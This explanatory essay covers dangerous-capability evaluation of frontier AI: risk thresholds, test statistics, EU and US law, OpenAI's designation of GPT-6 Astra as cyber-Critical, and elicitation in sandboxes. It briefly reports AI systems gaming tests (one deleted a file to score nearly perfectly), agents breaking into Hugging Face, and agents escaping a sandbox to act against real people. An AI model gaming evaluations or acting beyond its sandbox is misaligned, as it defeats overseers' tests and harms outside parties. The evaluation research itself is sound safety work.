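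However, when an estimate is very uncertain, a company can choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues warn that strict limits on risk would encourage companies to do this. A company can also get a reassuringly low score on a capability test by putting little effort into it, but an outside group can repeat the test and show that the model does better. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a company was wrong about how many terrorists would use its product. This advantage of capability tests is greatest when the model succeeds, because, as the previous section explained, a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt.

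### The case for looking at context instead

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption behind much of this reasoning, that safety or danger is a property of the model. Their best-known example is phishing, where the model's part is to write a persuasive e-mail about something such as an urgent deadline, with a link to click on. The e-mail is like thousands of others that people send at work. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only reliable way for a developer to stop a model from writing phishing e-mails would be to stop it from writing e-mails at all.

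They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Like OpenAI in its 2023 tests, they point out that information alone isn't enough. A weapon maker would also have to grow the organism without killing it or becoming infected, and then spread it. Most of the questions a weapon maker would ask are ordinary biology questions. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put most defences where the attack happens, such as e-mail scanners and lists of blocked websites against phishing. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

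In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that evaluators should test what a system can do and also study how people use it and how it affects society and institutions. Their reason was that the same output can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another.

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan extended their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same programs, along with better access to their own systems, to find and fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that adapting to earlier technologies was painless. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and schools, hospitals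 and power grids remain poorly defended today. But they argue that restrictions on powerful models gain a few months at most, because freely available models are so close behind. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attacks whether or not AI was involved.

If they are right, a high score on a hacking test could be good or bad news, because it shows that both attackers and defenders will soon have a new tool. Which group gains more depends on who uses it first and how quickly defenders can repair their systems, and evaluators cannot learn either of these from the model.

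This is a strong argument against treating a test score as a measure of harm, but a weaker one against testing for potential. The phishing example shows that a model often can't detect what its user intends, so safeguards inside the model will inevitably let some harmful requests through, which is another reason to find out what the model can do without those safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor want such tests to continue as an early warning for defenders. They want outsiders to run them, because a developer that built the best possible hacking system around its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product.

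The main disagreement is about what to do after a model gets a high score. Restricting access does little to prevent phishing, which criminals already did well without AI. It helps more when the model supplies a rare skill, but only until a freely available model has that skill too. Anthropic used the restriction on Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which also serves resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this programme important but insufficient, since many of the weakest organisations are not technology companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* is more critical, arguing that the focus on keeping bad actors out concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening defences.

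In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Developers have reason to pay some attention to the model because they decide whether to release it before people use it. A developer deciding whether to publish weights doesn't know who will use them over the next five years, so it can't assess the context directly and has to make assumptions about likely users. A threat model sets out those assumptions.

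### Potential for whom?

Potential can also be defined too broadly. With enough data and computing power, someone could retrain a model that only sorts e-mail until it could help design weapons. If a model's potential includes everything it could do after unlimited retraining, almost every model counts as dangerous, and the label no longer helps anyone decide which ones need precautions.

A model's potential should be defined as what a particular actor could achieve with it. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of what a model is capable of. A criminal group with $5,000 can't retrain the e-mail sorter into a weapons designer. A state with a data centre perhaps could, but it could also train a new model from scratch, so starting from the e-mail sorter would save it almost no money or time. Retraining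 should count towards a model's potential when starting from that model makes the result much cheaper or faster for the actor.

This reply works, but it concedes part of Narayanan and Kapoor's point by making danger depend on who might use the model as well as on the model itself. Two evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they have different attackers in mind. The danger can also change over time even if the model doesn't. If the price of an attempt halved, the criminal group in the previous section's example could afford twice as many, and its chance of at least one success would rise from about 44% to about 70%.

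American lawmakers have tried to define this kind of limit. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered models that showed high performance at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. This came close to the evaluators' idea of potential, but "easily" left open who would modify the model and with what budget. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, was more precise. Its final version would have covered a modified model in its own right if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

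### Where the law draws the line

The word "could" has two meanings in this debate. When evaluators say that a model could break into a network, they mean that it has the ability. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation should cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, they also meant models whose capabilities might not be known yet. A regulator can't use test results to decide which developers must run the tests, because it has to decide before there are any results.

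This helps to explain why American states start with the amount of computation used to train a model. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado, 2026) compares the statutes. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar figure, but added a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both additions and adopted California's language. Illinois has a matching law, and a draft federal bill uses the same definition. These laws are meant to prevent mass casualties and damage in the billions of dollars.

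Developers can estimate computation before training starts, and regulators can check it afterwards. However, it is only a stand-in for ability, which is a stand-in for risk. Maldonado notes that a distilled model can keep much of a larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation, and that newer reasoning models use much of their computation when answering questions, which the training total leaves out. Two equally capable models can therefore fall under different rules. She also cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although no model on the market had done so when the Biden administration first used the figure. The revenue test spares small companies a heavy burden, but it doesn't measure anything about the model, and a thief who steals a capable model gets the same ability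 whatever the company's size.

The European Union uses ability as its main criterion. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can challenge this presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, and can change the computation threshold as technology develops.

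The European definition compares models with each other rather than with a fixed level of danger. The most advanced model qualifies even if it would be useless to a terrorist. A model that can help make a weapon today could drop out of the category once better models appear, even though it would still be just as useful to a terrorist. One study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities by statistically combining scores on many existing tests into a few general measures of ability. This could show which models are the most advanced, but it would reveal little about a specific skill such as growing a pathogen.

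The European rules also cover context of use. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, and the Commission considers the number of registered users among other criteria. Other laws are almost entirely about use. Maldonado cites Colorado's and California's rules on automated decision-making, which deal with harms such as discrimination. Such rules can bind an employer or a bank but do much less about a criminal who downloads a model, which is why Anderljung and colleagues thought that sector-specific rules would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

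The EU's code of practice introduces the tests for specific dangers. Its safety chapter implements four duties that the Act places on developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Maldonado notes that the code narrows systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must sort risks into tiers with built-in safety margins and decide whether the risks are acceptable before going further with development or release. They also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

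This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024, which was to use computation as a first filter, ability as the main trigger for precautions, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the limits. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory, so a developer that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it meets them.

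## How a danger threshold becomes a test score

A company or regulator may decide to take precautions once a model can help someone attack critical infrastructure. To turn that decision into a test, evaluators have to settle who might attack whom, what those attackers can't do today, how much help would be dangerous, which safe task can stand in for the attack, and how well a model must do on that task to trigger the precautions. A mistake in an early step affects every later one, so even a well-run test is of little use if it measures a skill the attackers already have.

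### From a threat to a threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) follows one cyber example through these steps. An official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no hacking training to attack critical infrastructure. The official only has to consider the coming year and their own state, and experts will study the test results before anyone acts on them.

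These limits already rule out some threats, such as attacks on nuclear plants if the state has none. The official then narrows the threat model to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. Insiders can already program and know the systems, so a model would add little by helping with either. They also have less need to research the target from outside, but they lack skill at attacking computers. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose lateral movement as the critical capability. This is the ability to get from one computer to more important ones on the same network, in this case while still being able to run malicious code.

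They recommend looking for abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, usually by removing a bottleneck, taking over the hardest part of the work, or letting the attacker operate on a much larger scale.

If basic security software would catch the model's code before it did any damage, the code would probably be harmless in a monitored network, so one possible threshold is code that standard security products would probably miss. In their example, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a model that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. Evaluators can test this against the security products that operators in the state must use.

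Gekker and colleagues think a good threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, and that crossing it should make the attack in the threat model more likely. Experts who look at the results should also agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want any argument about the wording to happen while the test is being designed, because once a release depends on the answer, people have a reason to prefer one reading over another.

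The 10% is a working assumption, and a real threat model might require a different number. A 10% chance of success is poor odds for an insider who would be caught after one failed attempt, but even 1% might be enough for an insider who can practise on a copy of the network at home.

### Choosing the score that triggers action

Evaluators can't test the model on a working power company, so they need a proxy task, a safe or partial substitute for the harmful one. Here the task could be to reach and wipe a particular server on a simulated network with the required security products installed.

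Suppose they run this test twenty times and the model always fails. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all twenty runs about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. The evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance under 5%. But if they raised an alarm after any success in 29 runs, they would also raise it 44% of the time for a model that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts.

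More runs make it easier to tell the two models apart. With 100 runs, the evaluators could raise the alarm at five successes:

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

The indicator score, the result that signals that the model may have reached the threshold, is five successes in 100 runs. This 5% success rate is half the threshold of 10%, and the gap between them is the safety buffer. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000.

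This buffer covers only bad luck in the test runs. A real one must also allow for attackers getting better results from the model than the evaluators did (discussed in the next section), and for the developer improving the model before testing it again. If the model's success rate were 4% in March and 12% in June, the March test would more likely than not raise no alarm. Gekker and colleagues suggest including tasks that are easier than the threshold, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. With only very hard tasks, several models in a row might score zero before one suddenly succeeds.

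OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, calls these trigger scores "indicative thresholds". OpenAI fixes them in advance for its automated tests, but they don't decide the outcome alone. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The group can therefore overrule a broken test, but an outsider who knew both the score and the threshold still couldn't be sure of the verdict.

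### What a pass or a failure shows

When a model fails a proxy task, developers usually want to conclude that it can't do the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this follows only if no model could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task.

Lateral movement doesn't quite meet this condition in the insider example. Some insiders already have access to the server that matters and could wipe it without moving through the network. Others might persuade a colleague to give them a password. A model that failed all 100 runs could still help these people, for instance by writing the destructive code or a convincing message to the colleague.

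Evaluators can conclude from a pass that a model is dangerous only if being able to do the proxy task is close to sufficient for the harm. A model that wipes one simulated server may not get past a real security team, and losing one server may not interrupt the power supply.

Few tests meet both conditions. Basic tasks are often necessary for an attack but far from sufficient. A full simulation of an attack comes closer to being sufficient, but a model could fail it and still be able to carry out the attack by another route. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that before testing, evaluators see a 10% chance that a model could carry out a certain attack. They can give it a test of basic skills or a full simulation:

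| | Basic skills | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model passes | 95% | 30% |
| A harmless model passes | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after a pass | 21% | 77% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous after a failure | 1% | 7% |

The 21% comes from dividing the chance of a dangerous model passing by the chance of any model passing:

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.21

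It is very reassuring if a model fails the basic test, but a pass only doubles the evaluators' original 10% suspicion. Passing the full simulation is alarming, though a model that fails it is still almost as suspect as before. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap basic tests and pay for a simulation only if the model passes them. The Frontier Model Forum described roughly this order.

The calculation is based on the assumption that a pass reflects skill. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which a model had to extract hidden text from a file. Without ever opening the file, the model wrote a command and the output it expected, which was correct. It had evidently seen the exercise in training. In another case, an AI system had to produce output that matched the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

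Tests can also understate what a model can do. A model that does 90% of the work and fails at the last step gets zero if the evaluators count only complete successes. That may be reasonable when the threat is a model acting alone. In the insider example, though, a human developer could finish the job, so evaluators should give credit for each part of the attack. Internet access is a problem in either case, because a model that has it may look up a published solution, while a model without it lacks something almost every real attacker has.

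Barnett and Thiergart say a verdict of "safe" also assumes that the evaluators thought of every relevant threat and that they brought out the model's full ability. All three assumptions may be defensible when the danger is human misuse, because experts can try to work out what human attackers would do. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to defend them when the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might find a route to harm that no human would consider and that doesn't require the skills in the test.

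Barnett and Thiergart are even more doubtful about using today's tests to predict what the next model could do. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do come first, with enough time and computing power between them and the dangerous abilities for developers to run a test in the gap. Developers must also keep track of everything that improves models, including new data and algorithms. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

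They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to stop development of any high-risk system whose developer can't. They believe several of the assumptions can't be justified today, so the rule would stop much of the work at leading companies if regulators classed those companies' models as high-risk. A developer could reply that an imperfect proxy task can still be informative. In the invented example, failing the basic test cut the risk from 10% to 1%, even though 5% of dangerous models would have failed it. But outsiders can assess that reply only if the developer says how often it thinks a dangerous model would fail. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for an automatic halt.

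### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for harm

Companies differ in where they draw the line. METR counted thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of twelve companies' published safety policies in 2025, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies, using OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026:

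| Threshold | What a model has to do to reach it | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal | Ability |
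| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm | Added harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

Evaluators can largely check OpenAI's thresholds by testing the model. But testing the model alone can't show whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

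A single model can therefore reach one company's threshold but not the other's. Suppose a model automates the search for software flaws, but criminals already have other tools that do it nearly as well. The model would reach OpenAI's High level, but its added harm might be too small to reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues still think these two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, and that companies could agree on a common minimum at that level. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

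OpenAI considers added harm at an earlier stage, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. It tracks a type of capability only if the resulting harm would be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also includes a comparison with 2021 tools. The cyber thresholds include no such comparison, so a model's cyber level doesn't depend on how good other hacking tools have become.

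Each approach has a weakness under Gekker and colleagues' three requirements. A threshold for added harm is closely tied to the threat but hard to measure, and experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. A threshold for ability is easier to test, but under OpenAI's wording, two experts could see the same results and still disagree about whether three systems count as "many" or whether a particular company's network is "reasonably hardened".

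Anthropic's earlier policy acknowledged that a model able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could be a serious risk, but left the threshold and the necessary safeguards to be decided later. The February 2026 version dropped the category without deciding either, although the company still tests for cyber skills. Two months later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. So a company can respond strongly without a threshold, but outsiders then can't tell in advance what would make it respond, or check afterwards whether it should have responded sooner.

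### Why a dangerous model can still be released

OpenAI's framework separates what a model can do from whether the company may release it. The Safety Advisory Group first reviews a report on the test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write another report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The company's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

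A model that crosses a threshold therefore needs stronger safeguards but isn't banned. OpenAI can release even a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other company.

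At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse by customers before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards against customer misuse don't protect against a thief who copies the weights, an employee who misuses the model, or a model that attacks computers during training without being told to. A model that can break into well-defended systems might also be able to break into OpenAI's.

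In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

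"Cannot rule out" meant that Astra had done so well that OpenAI could no longer use its tests to argue that the ability was missing. The company wasn't yet claiming that the ability was there, but it still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

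Some work on Astra continued in environments that met the new rules. As of 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause was partly a response to a separate July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

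It is debatable whether OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra altogether. The rule to halt applied to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI hadn't yet placed Astra there. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only expects to reach that level, and OpenAI added them. But if a company can keep working on a model while its verdict is "cannot rule out", it has a reason to delay a final verdict.

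On 1 September, OpenAI made its final decision and designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known.

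Experts also led tests against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the computer's command line when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The new attacks on real software support the verdict more strongly than the perfect score on known flaws, because they are much closer to the harm itself. The perfect score is like a pass on the basic test in the invented example. A model that could attack unknown flaws would almost certainly pass, but so might one that had memorised the answers.

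They still don't match the threshold word for word. OpenAI's announcement described attacks on one browser and one operating system, apart from the V8 tests, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems. The framework also requires the model to work "without human intervention", but the announcement used the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step" and didn't explain how much the experts had helped. OpenAI may have had further evidence, and it promised more detail at launch. If Astra wasn't Critical, the mistake led only to a delay and safeguards that weren't needed, whereas wrongly placing a Critical model at High could have been much worse.

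In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more people working on defence. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal was one safeguard, alongside automatic filters and account monitoring. Under the framework, OpenAI sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement didn't include the level for refusals, so readers couldn't tell whether 91.5% was high enough.

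### The framework under revision

OpenAI applied the 2025 wording to Astra, although it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and intended to involve outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

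The same article reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that adds protection only after a model crosses a threshold can't help when the developer underestimates the model. A larger safety buffer would reduce this problem, and so would basic protections for every advanced model, whatever its test scores.

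OpenAI has moved towards basic protections for all its advanced models. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before it could move to public use.

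These reviews change the purpose of a capability threshold. Under the 2025 framework, crossing one was the main reason to add safeguards. Under the newer process, a model needs evidence of safety at every stage, and its abilities help determine how much is enough. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI planned to keep using alongside it.

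### Whether published results support the verdicts

Anterola and colleagues accuse AI companies of setting thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and of often relying on private tests that outsiders can't check. A company can then claim the same kind of safety commitment as its rivals while using a less strict threshold, which puts pressure on those rivals to loosen theirs.

The lack of justification matters most when a company concludes that a model is not dangerous enough to need more protection. To check that conclusion, a reader would need to know the model's score, the score that would have changed the conclusion, and why a model scoring below that threshold couldn't cause the harm. If a report gives only the model's score, the reader has to trust the company. Barnett and Thiergart argue that without such a justification, nobody should use the results to claim that a model is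 safe.

OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer. The company promises to publish the scope of its tests for major releases, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since published tasks may end up in the training data of later models and some could teach an attacker something. These reasons apply much less to the trigger score. A company could announce in advance that five successes in 100 runs would count as an alarm without revealing what the runs involved.

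OpenAI also defends the use of judgement on the grounds that an automated test may be faulty, and a fixed rule would force the company to act on the result anyway. Gekker and colleagues partly support this view, since they think that whether a model that solves 5% of a set of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. But they also want experts to be able to agree from the results on whether a model is dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group can use its judgement and still explain why it departed from the indicative threshold.

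Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies and a shared way of measuring it that outsiders could audit. Companies could still set stricter limits.

OpenAI has since suggested shared limits based mainly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text), combined with other evaluations. Under the proposal, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December, companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross a limit.

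Perplexity avoids many of the difficulties of proxy tasks because developers can calculate it without simulating an attack. A better score suggests that a model is more capable in general, but evaluators can't tell from it whether the model could move through a company's network or help to grow a pathogen. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code.

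## Bringing out a model's full ability in a sandbox

A trigger score of five successes in 100 runs may not protect people if the evaluators gave the model poor tools or stopped it too early, because an attacker with better tools might get 15 successes from the same model. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra computation or further training to get a model's best performance. They do this inside a sandbox.

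### Building the test

AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" has around 20 computers in four separate sections, according to The Decoder, and the model starts without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from section to section and finally reach a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

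The model also needs the tools a real attacker would have. A command line is easy to provide, but web access is harder because the model could look up published solutions to many hacking exercises. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave OpenAI's model gpt-oss a browser, but first had another model list the websites that held solutions. They blocked those sites and any page containing an exercise's hidden answer, and saw no cheating through the browser. An outside connection can also give a model a way out of the sandbox, as AISI found when its agents acted against real people.

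Evaluators usually limit computation by the total number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. No current model can take in that much text at once, so long attempts depend on software that replaces older text with a summary.

The score is the number of steps completed, and evaluators decide separately what feedback to give the model during the attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI told the models whether they had finished the whole attack but gave them no feedback on partial progress.

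Finally, evaluators need a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers keep "low-refusal" versions solely for testing and sometimes train them further in the dangerous skill.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also starts with the intruder already inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that a model that completes it can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* called for tests with active defenders, which AISI's later network, Zero Energy, also lacked.

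### Prompts, tools and memory

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to bring out more of a model's ability. It can turn a failure into a success if the model had misunderstood what the evaluators wanted.

A larger gain may come from the harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its commands and determines what it can remember. Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. The games don't test anything dangerous, but a hacking test also needs a harness, and a bad one can lower scores there too.

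OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

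OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two results published on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning and summarised long conversations.

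| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who kept the standard harness and paid for more reasoning would not have come close to the higher score. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the second harness than its best score on the standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

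ARC Prize reports one score from the standard harness, to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and another to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score is usually more relevant to a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attacker who can use the model can probably use those features too.

Comparisons between models still need a common harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which was still far ahead, but some of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

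### More attempts and more computation

As the password and e-mail examples showed, repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high chance of succeeding at least once. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much repeated attempts help. They tested models on mathematics, programming, medicine and expert-level questions, and let them submit new answers after the first one. Scores rose on every test where they tried this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, models eventually answered 1.71 times as many questions correctly as they had on the first attempt.

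Further attempts there added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points when they got no feedback. Evaluators should therefore give feedback only if the attacker in the threat model would get it too.

McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests. On the medical test, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best answer therefore suits only a threat model in which the attacker can tell which answer is best.

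Extra computation helped on some tests and hardly at all on others. On a set of 12 research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a programming test whose usual budget was already 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it raised scores by only 0.3 points. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate the ability of the newest models the most.

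AISI sometimes deliberately accepts this kind of understatement. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking exercises so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the exercises can no longer measure how long a task they can handle. Of the six exercises that would take a human expert more than eight hours, GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the limit and all six every time without it.

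The Last Ones is longer, and AISI gave the models more room. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and later reported three of ten. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten.

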